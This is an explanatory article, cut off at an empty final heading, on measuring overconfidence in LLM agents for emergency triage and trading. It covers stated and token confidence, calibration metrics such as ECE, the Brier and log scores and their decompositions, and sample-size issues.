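# Overconfidence in AI agents that make high-stakes decisions, and how to measure it

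## What does it mean for an AI agent to be overconfident?

An AI agent is overconfident when its judgments are right less often than the probabilities it gives them imply. For example, if it gives each of 100 diagnoses a 90% chance of being correct and only 70 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. An agent here is a program built around a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The program lets the model search records and take actions as well as write answers.

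Psychologists have documented overconfidence in people since at least the 1970s. It also matters in AI agents, because how far a nurse, a fund manager or another program relies on an agent's judgment depends partly on how sure the judgment looks. Researchers have built such agents for fields including emergency medicine and financial trading, where misplaced certainty has serious consequences.

### From a new case to an action

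Agents in both fields follow much the same loop. When a case arrives, the program searches a store of past cases for similar ones. The model reads the new case alongside them and forms a judgment, and the agent acts on it.

In an emergency department, the action is triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. Patients who need immediate life-saving treatment get level 1, and other high-risk patients get level 2. For stable patients, the nurse predicts how many resources, such as laboratory tests or scans, the visit will take: several for level 3, one for level 4, and none for level 5. People also find triage hard, and studies cited in the handbook found that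 59% of ESI assignments were accurate.

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes a triage agent built for Hong Kong's five-category scale, which resembles the ESI but sets a waiting-time target for each category. The model condenses the nurse's note, picks up to two relevant sections of the triage guideline and predicts which specialty will take the patient. The program then filters 3,000 earlier visits by age group and specialty and retrieves the closest matches. The model makes separate provisional recommendations from the category definitions, the guideline sections and the past cases, then reconciles them into one category with an explanation and a confidence label of high, medium or low. The stored visits record what nurses knew and decided at triage but not what later happened to the patients, so a close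 match shows how a nurse classified a similar patient, but that classification may have been wrong.

*Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for trading. Its agent, META, bets on the direction of stock-index futures, crude oil and Bitcoin, among other assets. It stores past trades, each with the state of the market, the action, the outcome and a short written reflection. The program converts recent prices into a list of numbers, compares it with every stored list, and retrieves at most five trades with a similarity score of 0.7 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. The model must select its evidence before it writes a rationale. It outputs a direction (long, a bet that the price will rise, or short, a bet that it will fall) and a confidence score. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, lists retrieving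 similar past episodes among the main uses of memory in trading agents.

A trade has both a direction, such as buy or sell, and a position size, which is the amount of money at stake, expressed as a number of shares or a percentage of the portfolio. An agent that puts 20% of its portfolio into a stock has chosen the same direction as one that puts in 1%, but it loses twenty times as much if the price falls by the same amount. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a trading benchmark in which each order includes a size and a confidence between 0 and 1. The agent in *FinPos* (2025) chooses the direction first and then the amount.

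### Where to read an agent's confidence

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that an agent's confidence can be found in its words, in the probabilities it computes for those words, and in its behaviour. A stated percentage is the easiest to get, since a prompt can ask for one. Token probabilities take more work. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every candidate token before it picks one. If a triage model must answer with a digit and gives "2" a probability of 0.7, then its token confidence in level 2 is 0.7. For longer answers, researchers multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens, usually with a correction for length. Behaviour includes hedging, declining to answer, passing the case to a person, and choosing the size of a trade.

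Most users see only the model's text, which sometimes doesn't indicate how confident the model is. The prompts in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) require an ESI level in a fixed format with room for one digit, so the answer doesn't show whether the model was certain or undecided between 2 and 3.

The three readings can disagree, and token probabilities can depend heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the preceding text when they measured the answer's token probability. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. On average, the stated percentage was better than token confidence at ranking right answers above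 wrong ones after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. Reasoning also distorts token probabilities, a problem Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of the token "C" at the end mostly reflects that sentence. This makes it hard to measure an agent's confidence from token probabilities, because agents usually reason before they act.

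When a model states its confidence as a percentage, it does not simply report its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that altering a model's internal activity just before the answer, where the token probabilities form, did not change the stated confidence. The stated confidence drew on a signal that appears after the answer is complete. Asking for a percentage can also change the answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared a prompt for stated confidence with a prompt for token confidence on a knowledge test in African languages, and found that models chose the same option under both prompts for only 73% of questions.

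We can infer an agent's confidence from its action only if we know the stakes. A bet that wins r points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the event's probability exceeds 1/(r+1). At r = 9, that threshold is 10%. If an agent orders a test under similar stakes, we can infer only that it puts the chance of disease above 10%. Likewise, an agent can call a patient urgent while believing the patient is probably fine.

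Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied this arithmetic to decisions that included screening for kidney disease. They posed the same choice as a probability threshold, as a pair of error penalties and as a bet. Weaker models acted differently depending on the wording, and often required a higher probability when the choice was worded as a bet. The strongest model in that comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra, stayed close to the instructed thresholds. For the best models, a single stated probability also captured over 90% of the predictive information about their decisions that all the other responses together contained.

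That is good news for anyone who relies on stated percentages, but Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a qualification in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision (diagnose, rule out or defer) in another. Adding the decision to the stated probability cut the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and by about 15% for the much smaller Llama 4 Scout. The stated probability therefore did not include everything the models had worked out.

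What an agent does depends on both its confidence and the threshold it applies, so an agent that commits too readily may be overconfident, or it may have sound probabilities and a threshold that is too low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o and three other models the option of declining to answer. Stated and token confidence each helped to predict when a model would decline. When the researchers amplified the internal activity that goes with high confidence in one model, Gemma 3 27B, it declined less often. Yamin and colleagues give a medical example, in which an agent that skips follow-up questions may be too sure of its diagnosis or may treat questions as a burden on the patient. These problems need different remedies, and we can't tell from the action alone which one applies.

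### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent judges ten cases, gives 90% to each judgment, and is right on six. Its accuracy, the share of correct judgments, is 60%. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 90% of the judgments it gives 90% should be correct. Here only 60% were, so the agent is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten cases make a small sample, but an agent with a true 90% chance of being right on each independent case would get six or fewer right by bad luck in only about one of every eighty sets of ten.

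Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, regardless of how high or low the probabilities are overall. The agent in the example has none, because it gives the same 90% to its right and wrong judgments. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not. Ties count as half, so ten identical forecasts score 0.5, the same as guessing. A perfect ranking scores 1. The "event" can be the agent being right or an outcome in the world, such as an admission to intensive care.

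An agent can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish its right judgments from its wrong ones, and vice versa. If the agent had given 60% to all ten judgments, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels would not have shown which four were wrong. If it had given 95% to the six right ones and 82.5% to the four wrong ones, its average confidence would still have been 90%, thirty points too high, but a colleague who rechecked the four least confident judgments would have caught every mistake.

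Lowering all the confidence scores by a common rule can correct their overall level without changing their ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard ranking as less useful in deployment than the level. That seems too strong for a department whose senior nurse has time to recheck five patients per shift, since the ranking determines which five. But it is right for an agent instructed to act alone when its confidence is above 90%, because whether it should act depends on how often it is correct at that confidence.

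### Three human forms of overconfidence

Psychologists distinguish three errors that are all commonly called overconfidence, and Michael and colleagues apply the distinction to models. Overestimation is thinking you are better than you are, as when a student expects 80 marks and gets 60. Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that you are better than others. Overprecision is excessive certainty that you know the truth. It often leads to ranges that are too narrow, as when a forecaster gives "90% ranges" for tomorrow's price and the price lands outside them half the time.

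Researchers usually ask a model how sure it is that an answer is correct. This doesn't distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right. To separate the two, researchers can have the model predict its score on a whole test and rate its certainty about that prediction. For example, a student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed has underestimated her score, but she is also overprecise because she was too sure of her prediction. Michael and colleagues leave that experiment to others and measure overestimation and overprecision together, as average confidence minus accuracy.

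The LifeEval task comes close to a test of ranges. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year range, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the correct probability was 9.6%.

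Overplacement is the hardest to measure in a model. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had models answer as an expert, a layman or a random person, and compared their overconfidence in those roles with their overconfidence when answering as themselves. This compares a model with its own imitations of other people, so it reveals little about whether the model would rank itself too high against a real triage nurse. A more direct test would ask the agent whether it or the nurse is more likely to be right, then score both on the same patients.

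### Why triage and trading are hard settings

Some errors in these fields do more harm than others. Under-triage, judging a patient less urgent than the patient is, can delay the recognition of a life-threatening illness. Over-triage takes staff and beds from other patients and worsens crowding. An agent that assigns level 2 on a modest suspicion may be weighing those harms sensibly, but a plain count of its errors would make it look worse. In trading, the loss from an error grows with position size, so an agent that wins nine small trades and loses one large one can be 90% accurate and still lose money.

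Statisticians distinguish missing information, or epistemic uncertainty, from irreducible chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. A pending blood result is missing information. If two patients match on every available reading and only one deteriorates, that is chance, as far as anyone at the triage desk can tell. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend retrieval or further training for missing information and abstention for chance. Abstention fits triage badly because the nurse who takes over faces the same chance and someone still has to choose a triage level. A middling probability, weighed against the harm each error would do, seems a better response.

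How confident an agent should be depends on what information is available to it. On LifeEval, even the best possible guesser would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, because a person's sex and current age leave so much uncertain. An agent that reports 90% confidence from those facts alone is overconfident, however well it reasons. Adding a medical history would raise the highest achievable success rate.

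Finally, feedback is late or noisy. The "correct" triage level in a dataset is often what a nurse wrote down. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) used one set of hospital records labelled with nurses' first assessments, which they consider quite prone to mistakes, and another that three experts had relabelled in hindsight. Wong and Wong followed up 226 of their 236 test patients and found that the nurses' initial triage had missed 13 of the 130 whose condition later proved severe. An agent that relies on a case store filled with such labels will use old mistakes as precedents.

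Trading outcomes are known sooner, but Zhu and colleagues warn that profit is a noisy measure of skill, since it may come from a rising market or a favoured type of stock rather than the agent's choices. An agent like META, which stores each trade with its outcome, will record a lucky win as a success and may retrieve it the next time prices look similar.

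## How is confidence scored against what happened?

An evaluator scores an agent's confidence by recording the probabilities it states, waiting for the outcomes and comparing the two. The same agent can do well on one score and badly on another. For example, it may rank patients by risk fairly well but state probabilities that are less accurate than giving every patient the average risk.

### Recording the forecast

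The event needs a definition precise enough that two people who check the records later will agree on whether it happened. "The patient deteriorates" is too vague, but "the patient dies or enters intensive care within 24 hours of triage" and "the share closes higher ten trading days from now than today" would both work. The time limit, or horizon, is part of the definition because a patient who is unlikely to need intensive care today may be likely to need it within a month.

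The agent then gives a probability, and the program stores it with a timestamp and a copy of the information the agent had. After the horizon has passed, someone who hasn't seen the forecast marks the event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. This assumes the outcome is available and undisputed, which it often isn't when treatment changes what happens.

Testing an agent on past cases avoids the wait for outcomes, as long as the agent can't already know them. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether share prices would be higher ten trading days after a given date. Every date fell after the models' training data ended, and Aggarwal sealed the outcomes when building the questions. Any search tool or case store the agent uses needs the same cut-off date, because a single record from the following week could reveal the answer.

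An agent that works in steps may state a new probability at each one, so the evaluator also has to choose which to score. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had agents state their confidence at every step of household, text-game and shopping tasks, and scored each statement against whether the whole task succeeded. A simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.787 to 0.855 on the three kinds of task. An agent's confidence could therefore score well just by tracking how long the task had run. Comparing forecasts from the same stage, such as triage, is safer.

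Scoring also requires a rule for missing answers. Hathidara counts an unreadable confidence as 50%. Aggarwal scores only the decisions in which a model committed to an answer (257 of about 480 in one condition), so the scores don't show how good the models' probabilities would have been on the cases they declined.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a triage agent estimates each of 200 patients' probability of deteriorating within 24 hours. It assigns 90% to 50 patients, of whom 25 deteriorate, and 10% to the other 150, of whom 15 deteriorate. The base rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

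A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If an agent is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The agent's point for 10% forecasts is on the diagonal, but its point for 90% forecasts is far below it, because only 50% of those forecasts came true.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read points below the diagonal as overconfidence, which is right when the probability is the agent's confidence in its own answer. When it is the probability of an event, a point above the diagonal can also show overconfidence. For example, if 20% of the patients given a 10% risk of deteriorating had deteriorated, the agent would have been too sure that those patients were safe.

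The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the vertical gaps, weighting each gap by the number of cases at that point. Here the gap is 40 percentage points for a quarter of the patients and zero for the rest, so the ECE is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.10.

Most agents use more than two values, so evaluators sort the forecasts into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. The result depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose an agent says 62% for 100 patients, of whom 68 deteriorate, and 68% for another 100, of whom 62 deteriorate. With one bin from 60% to 70%, the two errors cancel and the ECE is zero, but with two five-point bins it is 0.06. On real data, Aggarwal's ECE rose from 0.079 to 0.211 when the number of bins went from 5 to 10. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted model that predicts the outcome from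 the forecast, but the estimate depends on how good that model is.

A low ECE doesn't show discrimination either. In the triage example, an agent that said 20% for all 200 patients would have an ECE of zero. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same point about a model that always states its average accuracy.

### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. In the triage example, each 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the patient deteriorates and 0.81 if not, and each 10% forecast scores the reverse. The agent's forecasts score 0.81 for 40 patients and 0.01 for the other 160, which adds up to 34, or 0.17 per patient.

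Squaring the gap may look arbitrary, but it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the agent reports c. With probability p the penalty is (1 − c)², and otherwise it is c². The average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The reported confidence c affects only the second term on the right, which is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise. Reporting a confidence above or below p therefore makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

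Some scoring rules that look reasonable reward an agent for misreporting its confidence. One such rule averages the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42, but a forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the agent can expect a better score by being overconfident. Accuracy has a different weakness. It depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls, so forecasts of 51% and 99% score the same.

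*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that an improper scoring rule can reward extreme overconfidence. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed too closely, and the typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread. They widened or narrowed all the forecasts by a common factor and looked for the factor that scored best. The best factors under four proper scores were between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the forecasts. Under two improper scores, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which would have made the already overconfident forecasts almost certain of a single value.

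The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the agent gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If the triage agent had said 99% instead of 90% for its 50 high-risk patients, its Brier score would have risen from 0.17 to 0.19 and its log score from 0.54 to 0.82. A single forecast of 100% for an event that doesn't happen makes the log score infinite, so anyone who uses it should decide beforehand whether to cap the penalty.

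The choice between the Brier score and the log score depends partly on the level of risk at which people act. Gneiting and Raftery describe how each proper score weights the possible thresholds for action, such as "order the test if the risk exceeds 5%". The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives a 5% threshold about five times the weight of a 50% threshold. For a triage desk, where a small chance of a heart attack is reason enough to act, the log score seems worth reporting as well as the Brier score.

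### Splitting the Brier score

A single score can't show whether an agent's problem is poor calibration or poor discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency among cases that received it. Despite the name, lower reliability is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between those observed frequencies and the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and no forecaster can change it.

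For the triage agent:

- Reliability = 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.5)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0.04
- Resolution = 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.2)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.03
- Uncertainty = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

These give 0.04 − 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.17.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives an easier way to calculate the same numbers. We score three sets of forecasts: the agent's own, a corrected set that replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened when the agent stated it, and a set that uses the base rate for every case. Reliability is how much the correction improves the agent's score, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the base rate.

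| Forecasts for the 200 patients | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as stated (90% or 10%) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Base rate (20% for everyone) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Corrected agent (50% or 10%) | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.73 |

The agent does worse than the base rate on both proper scores, even though its AUROC is 0.73. Pairing each of the 40 patients who deteriorated with each of the 160 who didn't gives 6,400 pairs. The agent gave the higher probability to the patient who deteriorated in 3,375 pairs and tied in 2,650. Counting each tie as half gives the AUROC of 0.73. The agent usefully identified a group of patients at five times the risk of the others, but it exaggerated the risk so much that anyone who takes its probabilities literally would be better off using the base rate.

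Correcting 90% to 50% fixes this without changing the ranking. However, the 0.13 comes from the same patients used to make the correction, so a hospital would need to check it on new patients.

Correction also cannot restore information that a forecast leaves out. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes a population in which half the people have a 90% chance of an event and half have a 10% chance. A forecast of 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while forecasting 90% for one group and 10% for the other would score 0.09. Relabelling the 50% cannot recover the 0.16 difference, because the forecast doesn't show who belongs to which group. Similarly, the charts of the 50 high-risk patients might separate 25 who are very sick from 25 who are fine, and neither the reliability diagram nor Murphy's split would reveal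 it.

### Choosing a fair comparison

A skill score compares the agent's score with that of a reference forecast. For the Brier score, it is 1 − (agent's score ÷ reference's score), so 1 is perfect, 0 matches the reference and a negative value is worse than the reference. The triage agent's skill score against the base rate is 1 − 0.17/0.16 = −0.06, and it would be 0.19 after correction.

Raw Brier scores are hard to compare between places because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. In a department where 5% of patients deteriorate, quoting 5% for everyone scores 0.0475. An agent that scored 0.05 there would do worse than quoting the base rate, although 0.05 looks far better than 0.17. The skill score helps, but it is not quite proper when the sample is small. It also gives the base-rate forecast a slight advantage if the rate comes from the test patients, because nobody knew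 that rate in advance.

Siegert warns that the base rate is often too easy to beat. In one example, forecasts of European summer temperature looked about twice as informative when compared with the long-run climate as when compared with a simple forecast based on the previous summer. In triage, the deterioration rate at each level that nurses assign would be a tougher and more useful reference. An agent that beats the overall base rate but not this reference adds nothing to what the nurse already knew.

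### Scoring without bins

Murphy's split works well when an agent gives only a few round-number probabilities. When every forecast is different, evaluators have to group them into bins, and the parts may no longer add up to the Brier score. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) found that reliability diagrams for one set of rain forecasts in Niger changed drastically depending on whether 9, 10 or 11 bins were used. The paper's alternative method, CORP, chooses the bins from the data.

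The method assumes that events should not become less frequent as the forecast rises. It sorts the cases by forecast and looks for places where the observed frequency falls. It pools the cases on either side of each fall, gives them their average frequency, and repeats until no falls remain. Suppose an agent gives five events probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means the event happened. The frequency falls between the second and third cases, so the method gives both a frequency of 50%. The corrected forecasts are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%.

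The score then splits as in Siegert's version. Miscalibration is the Brier score of the original forecasts minus that of the corrected ones. Discrimination is the Brier score from always forecasting the base rate minus that of the corrected forecasts. For the 200 patients, the result is the same as Murphy's because the agent used two values and the observed frequency was higher for the higher value.

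One of the rain forecasts is a real counterpart to the triage agent. It came from the 52-run system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which Dimitriadis and colleagues describe as world-leading. Its Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. It had better discrimination than two of the three rival forecasts (0.044, against 0.032 and 0.030), but its miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed this advantage.

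CORP and Murphy's split give different results when an event happens more often after an agent's lower forecasts than after its higher ones. Murphy's resolution can still be high, because it measures how much the event's frequency varies between forecasts, regardless of direction. CORP pools such forecasts together and gives them almost no discrimination. In Aggarwal's study, the models' AUROC was 0.346, so they tended to give higher probabilities to events that didn't happen than to events that did. The CORP split was 0.039 for miscalibration, 0.008 for discrimination and 0.250 for uncertainty. Subtracting discrimination from the sum of the other two gives a Brier score of 0.281, and the skill score was −0.124. The low discrimination score alone doesn't show whether the forecasts were reversed or unrelated to the outcomes.

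Because CORP fits its correction to the same outcomes it then scores, even a perfectly calibrated agent will show some miscalibration by chance. To allow for this, Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate outcomes many times, assuming the stated probabilities are right, redraw the diagram each time, and mark the band where most of the curves fall. A curve is good evidence of miscalibration only if it goes outside that band.

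### Scoring stated ranges

A trading agent may give a range for a price instead of the probability that it will rise. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges, so 90% ranges should contain the price about 90% of the time. Coverage alone is easy to game, because an agent could reach 90% by giving an absurdly wide range nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time.

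Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. Suppose one agent gives a 90% range of 95 to 105 for a price, another gives 90 to 110, and the price ends at 107. The first agent scores 10 + 20 × 2 = 50, and the second scores 20. If the price had ended at 100, the first agent would have scored 10 and the second 20.

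In a simulation of 100,000 forecasts, Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of setting 95% ranges for a series whose volatility kept changing. With all three, almost exactly 95% of outcomes fell within the range. The method with the narrowest ranges on average did not get the best interval score, because it shrank its range to a single point when the series was most volatile. A trading agent that set its ranges this way would look well calibrated over a year even though it was dangerously overconfident during a crash.

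### Rare and costly errors

If an agent predicts a 90% chance that a patient will collapse and the patient stays well, its Brier score for that prediction is 0.81. It gets the same score if it predicts a 10% chance and the patient collapses, although in triage the second mistake can do far more harm.

A rare failure also barely changes an average. Suppose an agent sees 1,000 patients, ten of whom have early sepsis. It gives each of those ten a 2% chance of deteriorating, and eight do. Even if its other forecasts are perfectly calibrated, this adds less than 0.01 to the ECE. For risk-averse uses, the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. That is 0.40 for the 200 patients, which makes the problem with the 90% forecasts obvious. But it wouldn't reveal the problem with the sepsis patients if they shared a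 bin with 400 others at a true risk of 2%, because only about 4% of the whole bin would deteriorate, so the evaluator has to score the sepsis patients separately.

Good calibration doesn't prevent missed patients either. In the triage example, exactly 10% of the patients given a 10% forecast deteriorated, but they made up 15 of the 40 patients who deteriorated overall. Whether 10% is low enough to leave someone in the waiting room depends on how much harm a delay would do, which calibration scores don't measure.

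### How many cases are enough?

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in each of 50 judgments and gets 40 right. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n). If we use the observed 80% as p, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy is 1.8 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. If we assume the agent's claim is correct and use 90%, the standard error is 4.2 points and the gap is 2.4 standard errors. The second calculation seems the better test of the claim. An agent with a true 90% chance of being right on each independent judgment would get 40 or fewer right only about one time in forty.

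Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against the first calculation for small samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals built that way contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width, as if the model could never fail. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 67% to 89% and just excludes 90%. The agent is therefore probably overconfident, but 50 cases are too few to tell whether it is off by one point or by twenty.

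A study needs about 140 predictions made with 90% confidence to measure how often they are correct to within five percentage points. If the agent gives 90% confidence for a quarter of its patients, the study needs about 550 patients.

Chance alone can also push up the ECE in small samples, because gaps in different bins can't cancel. For perfectly calibrated forecasts of 50%, the average gap is 19 points in a bin of five cases and about 6 points in a bin of 50. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew 100 random subsets at each of several sizes from a 771-item test and found that the ECE varied substantially more between small subsets than between large ones.

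All these figures assume independent cases. If an agent updates its forecast every hour for the same patient, or if twelve models forecast the same stock on the same day, the forecasts share an outcome and tend to be wrong together. Ten-day trading forecasts made on consecutive days also overlap, with nine days of price movement in common.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect estimates the loss of information as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of forecasts per case and ρ is the correlation between their errors. *GYROval* (2026) applies it to language models. With 50 patients, ten forecasts for each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 500 forecasts carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that correcting for correlated errors tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions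 about each passage.

Aggarwal handles this by resampling whole cases, together with every model's forecasts for them, and recomputing the score each time. Hathidara resamples whole tasks in the live experiments but single steps in the recorded ones, and warns that the intervals for the recorded experiments are too narrow. Even the right method needs enough cases. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the standard minimum for one common correction, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were also unreliable in small samples.

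A comparison of two agents is more precise if both see the same patients. Miller recommends subtracting their scores case by case, because some patients are hard for both agents and that shared difficulty cancels out. If the two agents' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate groups of patients. The same method works for comparing one agent with and without retrieved cases.

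### Should every evaluation report calibration?

Developers rarely publish any of these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of capability and safety tests but none on calibration, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had covered it. They attribute the omission more to convention than to difficulty, because most benchmarks already mark each answer right or wrong and a prompt can ask for the model's confidence. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method.

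This seems right for tests with clear answers, but a column with only the ECE would be easy to game, because a model could score well by stating its average accuracy every time. The Brier score with its split, the AUROC and the number of independent cases would be much harder to game together. Open-ended answers remain a problem, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge. A triage agent's explanation and care plan can be partly right, and researchers haven't agreed on what 80% confidence in such an answer would mean.

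## What counts as the outcome when the decision changes what happens?

A triage forecast can change what happens to the patient, so it is harder to score than a rain forecast, which has no effect on the rain. If the triage forecast leads a doctor to treat the patient early, the predicted harm may never happen. A large trade can likewise move the price that the agent was predicting. Before dealing with these effects, evaluators have to choose which event to treat as the outcome.

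### Yardsticks for triage

Wong and Wong point out that there is no universally accepted gold standard for how urgent a patient really was on arrival. Evaluators use substitutes, which reward different things:

| Yardstick | An agent scores well if it... | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's or doctor's triage level | imitates the staff | Staff errors count as correct answers |
| Panel of experts rereading the notes | applies the rules as experienced staff would | Experts can share a blind spot |
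| Admission to hospital | predicts what doctors will decide | Depends on free beds and local habits |
| Intensive care | predicts who gets an intensive care bed | Misses patients whom doctors thought too frail to benefit |
| Death | predicts the worst outcome | Rare, and misses emergencies that treatment reversed |

The triage level that staff assigned is the easiest label to get because every visit already has one. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) used it to score seven models on 39,375 visits to a Greek hospital. They compared each model's triage level and admission forecast with the physicians' decisions and did not follow up with the patients, so a model's score fell when it disagreed with a physician who was wrong. Triage mistakes are common. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax,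 Warton and colleagues (2023) estimated that staff mistriaged a third of 5.3 million US visits and recognised only 66% of critically ill patients.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 are seriously ill. The nurse marks 15 of those 20 as urgent and everyone else as able to wait. Measured against the nurse's levels, an agent that always copies the nurse scores 100%, while an agent that correctly marks all 20 as urgent scores only 95%. If the copying agent states 99% confidence throughout, it also looks well calibrated. But it has judged only 95 patients correctly, and the other five are seriously ill people it marked as able to wait.

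A panel can correct a busy nurse's mistakes. Wong and Wong's panel saw only what the nurse had recorded at triage, which is fair because nobody could have known a later blood result at that point. However, a patient whom every expert would have let wait may collapse an hour later. The triage level a panel assigns can show whether an agent applied the triage rules well, but testing a stated probability of deterioration requires knowing what happened to the patient.

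Even then, someone may have to judge what happened. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Thinking to predict a complication in which the brain loses blood supply after a burst aneurysm. Three specialists who hadn't seen the forecasts decided whether it had occurred between days 3 and 14. They could not classify 15 of the 216 patients, and the main analysis left those out. The study compared forecasts made on days 1, 3 and 5, so it also excluded patients who died before day 5, and its scores apply only to people who survived that long. A forecast on day 5 could come after the complication had begun, so the researchers went back to the records to date each onset and reran the analysis.

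Combining outcomes doesn't avoid these choices. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of Covid-19 models, explains that a model trained to predict "death or intensive care" gives a high risk both to patients close to death and to patients doctors had already prioritised for an intensive care bed. Reporting each outcome separately, with its own time limit, seems better.

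### Outcomes that nobody sees

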